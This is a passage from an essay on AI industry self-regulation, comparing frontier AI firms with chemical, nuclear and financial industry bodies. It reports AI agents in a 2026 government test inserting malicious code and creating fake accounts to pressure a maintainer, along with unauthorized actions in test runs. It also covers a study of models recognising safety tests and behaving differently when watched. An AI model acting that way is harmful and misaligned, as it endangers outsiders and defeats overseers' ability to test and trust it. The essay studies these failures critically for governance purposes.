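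Responsible Care's members probably reduced accidents, which cost them money, but not pollution, which often didn't. This suggests that AI companies will work harder on faults that annoy customers than on dangers customers never notice. Wang and colleagues' scores loosely fit this pattern, since the companies could show very little about how they protect model weights. The overlap between safety and what customers want also makes it easy to present ordinary product development as safety work, which was Ren and co-authors' complaint about benchmarks.

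Many people on safety teams clearly believe in their work. They can turn an empty policy into a real one, as happened at the agency Tilcsik studied, but decoupling can also happen when staff are sincere. Sincere employees can make a weak policy more convincing, because outsiders who meet them reasonably conclude that the company cares about safety, although they have only learned that some of its staff do.

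### When a model recognizes the test

An AI model may detect that it is in a safety test and behave differently in response, much as an attacker can plan around an airport's visible rules. The test then reassures people without showing how the model behaves outside it, which is close to Schneier's idea of security theater.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no real-world harm. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common such conduct was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, while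 two newer Anthropic models did so in 0.3% and 0% of theirs.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit this large apparent improvement to better alignment, because the possibility of an alignment test came up far more often in the newer models' written reasoning than in that of Mythos 5, where it came up in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement training explains.

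An invented example shows how quickly a good test result loses value when a model can recognize tests. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model never attacks outsiders. An unsafe model attacks in 60% of the runs it treats as real work, but never when it recognizes a test. Testers run 20 challenges and see no attacks.

| Share of tests an unsafe model recognizes | Chance that it passes all 20 | Chance that a model that passes is safe |
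|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 90 million | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.08% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 29% | 78% |
| 99% | 89% | 53% |

In the last row, a pass gives the testers almost no information. A failure would still be informative, because only an unsafe model attacks in this example. The institute's researchers likewise recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

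Volkswagen cheated on its emissions tests on purpose, but an AI company's safety tests can become misleading without anyone intending it, because a model can learn to recognize tests as a by-product of training. A developer could therefore run every promised test in good faith and still learn less from the tests with each new model, which would be means-ends decoupling. It would become safety-washing if the developer knew about the problem and still presented the clean results as proof of safety.

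The study also found a gap between what models said and what they did. When the researchers recreated the original incident, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. Testers who only question a model may therefore be misled, like an inspector who reads a company's code of ethics but never visits the factory. More realistic tests would help, as would monitoring models in ordinary use, much like testing a diesel car on the road. But recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model misbehaves elsewhere, and the newer models may really be better.

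### The Frontier Model Forum and a planned standards authority

The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI companies founded in 2023, describes three tasks: identifying good practices and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping companies share information with governments, academics and others. The table compares the Forum with the conditions under which self-regulation seemed to work elsewhere.

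| Condition | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|
| Shared fate | Partly, since one company's accident could bring new rules for all, but rivals may gain customers from its troubles |
| Sanctions | None among its three tasks |
| Measurable standards | Guidance on testing, without an agreed measure of safety |
| Few members | Yes |
| Regulator in reserve | Some legal powers, but no American agency that licenses and inspects AI developers as the NRC does reactors |
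| Money lost by breaking promises | Sometimes, when a failure would also damage the product |

RAND, a research organization, studied systems for making companies comply with security rules and concluded that these systems need capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The Forum's stated tasks cover part of the first two but not verification or enforcement. In this respect, the Forum resembles the early Responsible Care program more than INPO.

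Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful, arguing in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups were key to making aviation and nuclear power safer, and that similar groups could use AI companies' expertise to address new risks. That expertise is an advantage because few people outside these companies have trained a frontier model. But American electric utilities mostly had local monopolies when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so a utility could help another run its reactor safely without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, so one that stops development for safety reasons may help its rivals.

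The companies are also planning a stronger measure, a new standards body. They want to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that Hassabis proposed the idea and that OpenAI has confirmed it is working on it with Google and Anthropic.

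FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and the SEC supervises it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies intend to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch the body by early 2027. They would be copying FINRA without its public regulator. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that this omission is serious. The companies could still begin privately and accept a public supervisor later, and a body that tests models and publishes the results would improve on the Forum even without one.

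### Routes of exposure for AI

Outsiders exposed the older cases through tests, leaks, lawsuits and employees who spoke up. Each route exists for AI, with different limits.

Outside testing has already produced results. According to CTech, UK AISI found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs during the July incident, 17 by Anthropic's agent and two by OpenAI's. The institute published this within about a week of noticing unusual data leaving its systems. But it gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements, which a company could decline to renew. It also couldn't confidently explain the models' conduct because it lacked information about their training, like engineers who can drive a car but can't read its software.

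Testers make mistakes as well. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out that nobody had been monitoring these tests properly. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. The institute disclosed its own failure along with the models', which is a good reason to trust its account.

Whistleblower laws protect some employees. California's law bars large developers from retaliating against staff who work on catastrophic risks and report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. It does less for employees who consider a decision reckless but legal, or whose jobs have nothing to do with those risks. Fixler at DWS and Haugen at Facebook could take their complaints to the SEC because their employers had made claims to investors, and an employee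 of a publicly traded AI company could do the same.

Employees can also resign and explain why. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, from Digital Market Reports, reports that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

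These departures are evidence that some well-placed employees had lost confidence in their companies, and leaving probably hurt their careers. But Haugen brought thousands of pages that journalists and courts could check, while "broken" and "not acting responsibly" are judgments that colleagues who stayed may sincerely dispute. Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because the person in charge of writing a company's safety reports is in a good position to know what they leave out. An investigator could ask Robinson which statements in the reports were misleading and check the answer against OpenAI's internal test results.
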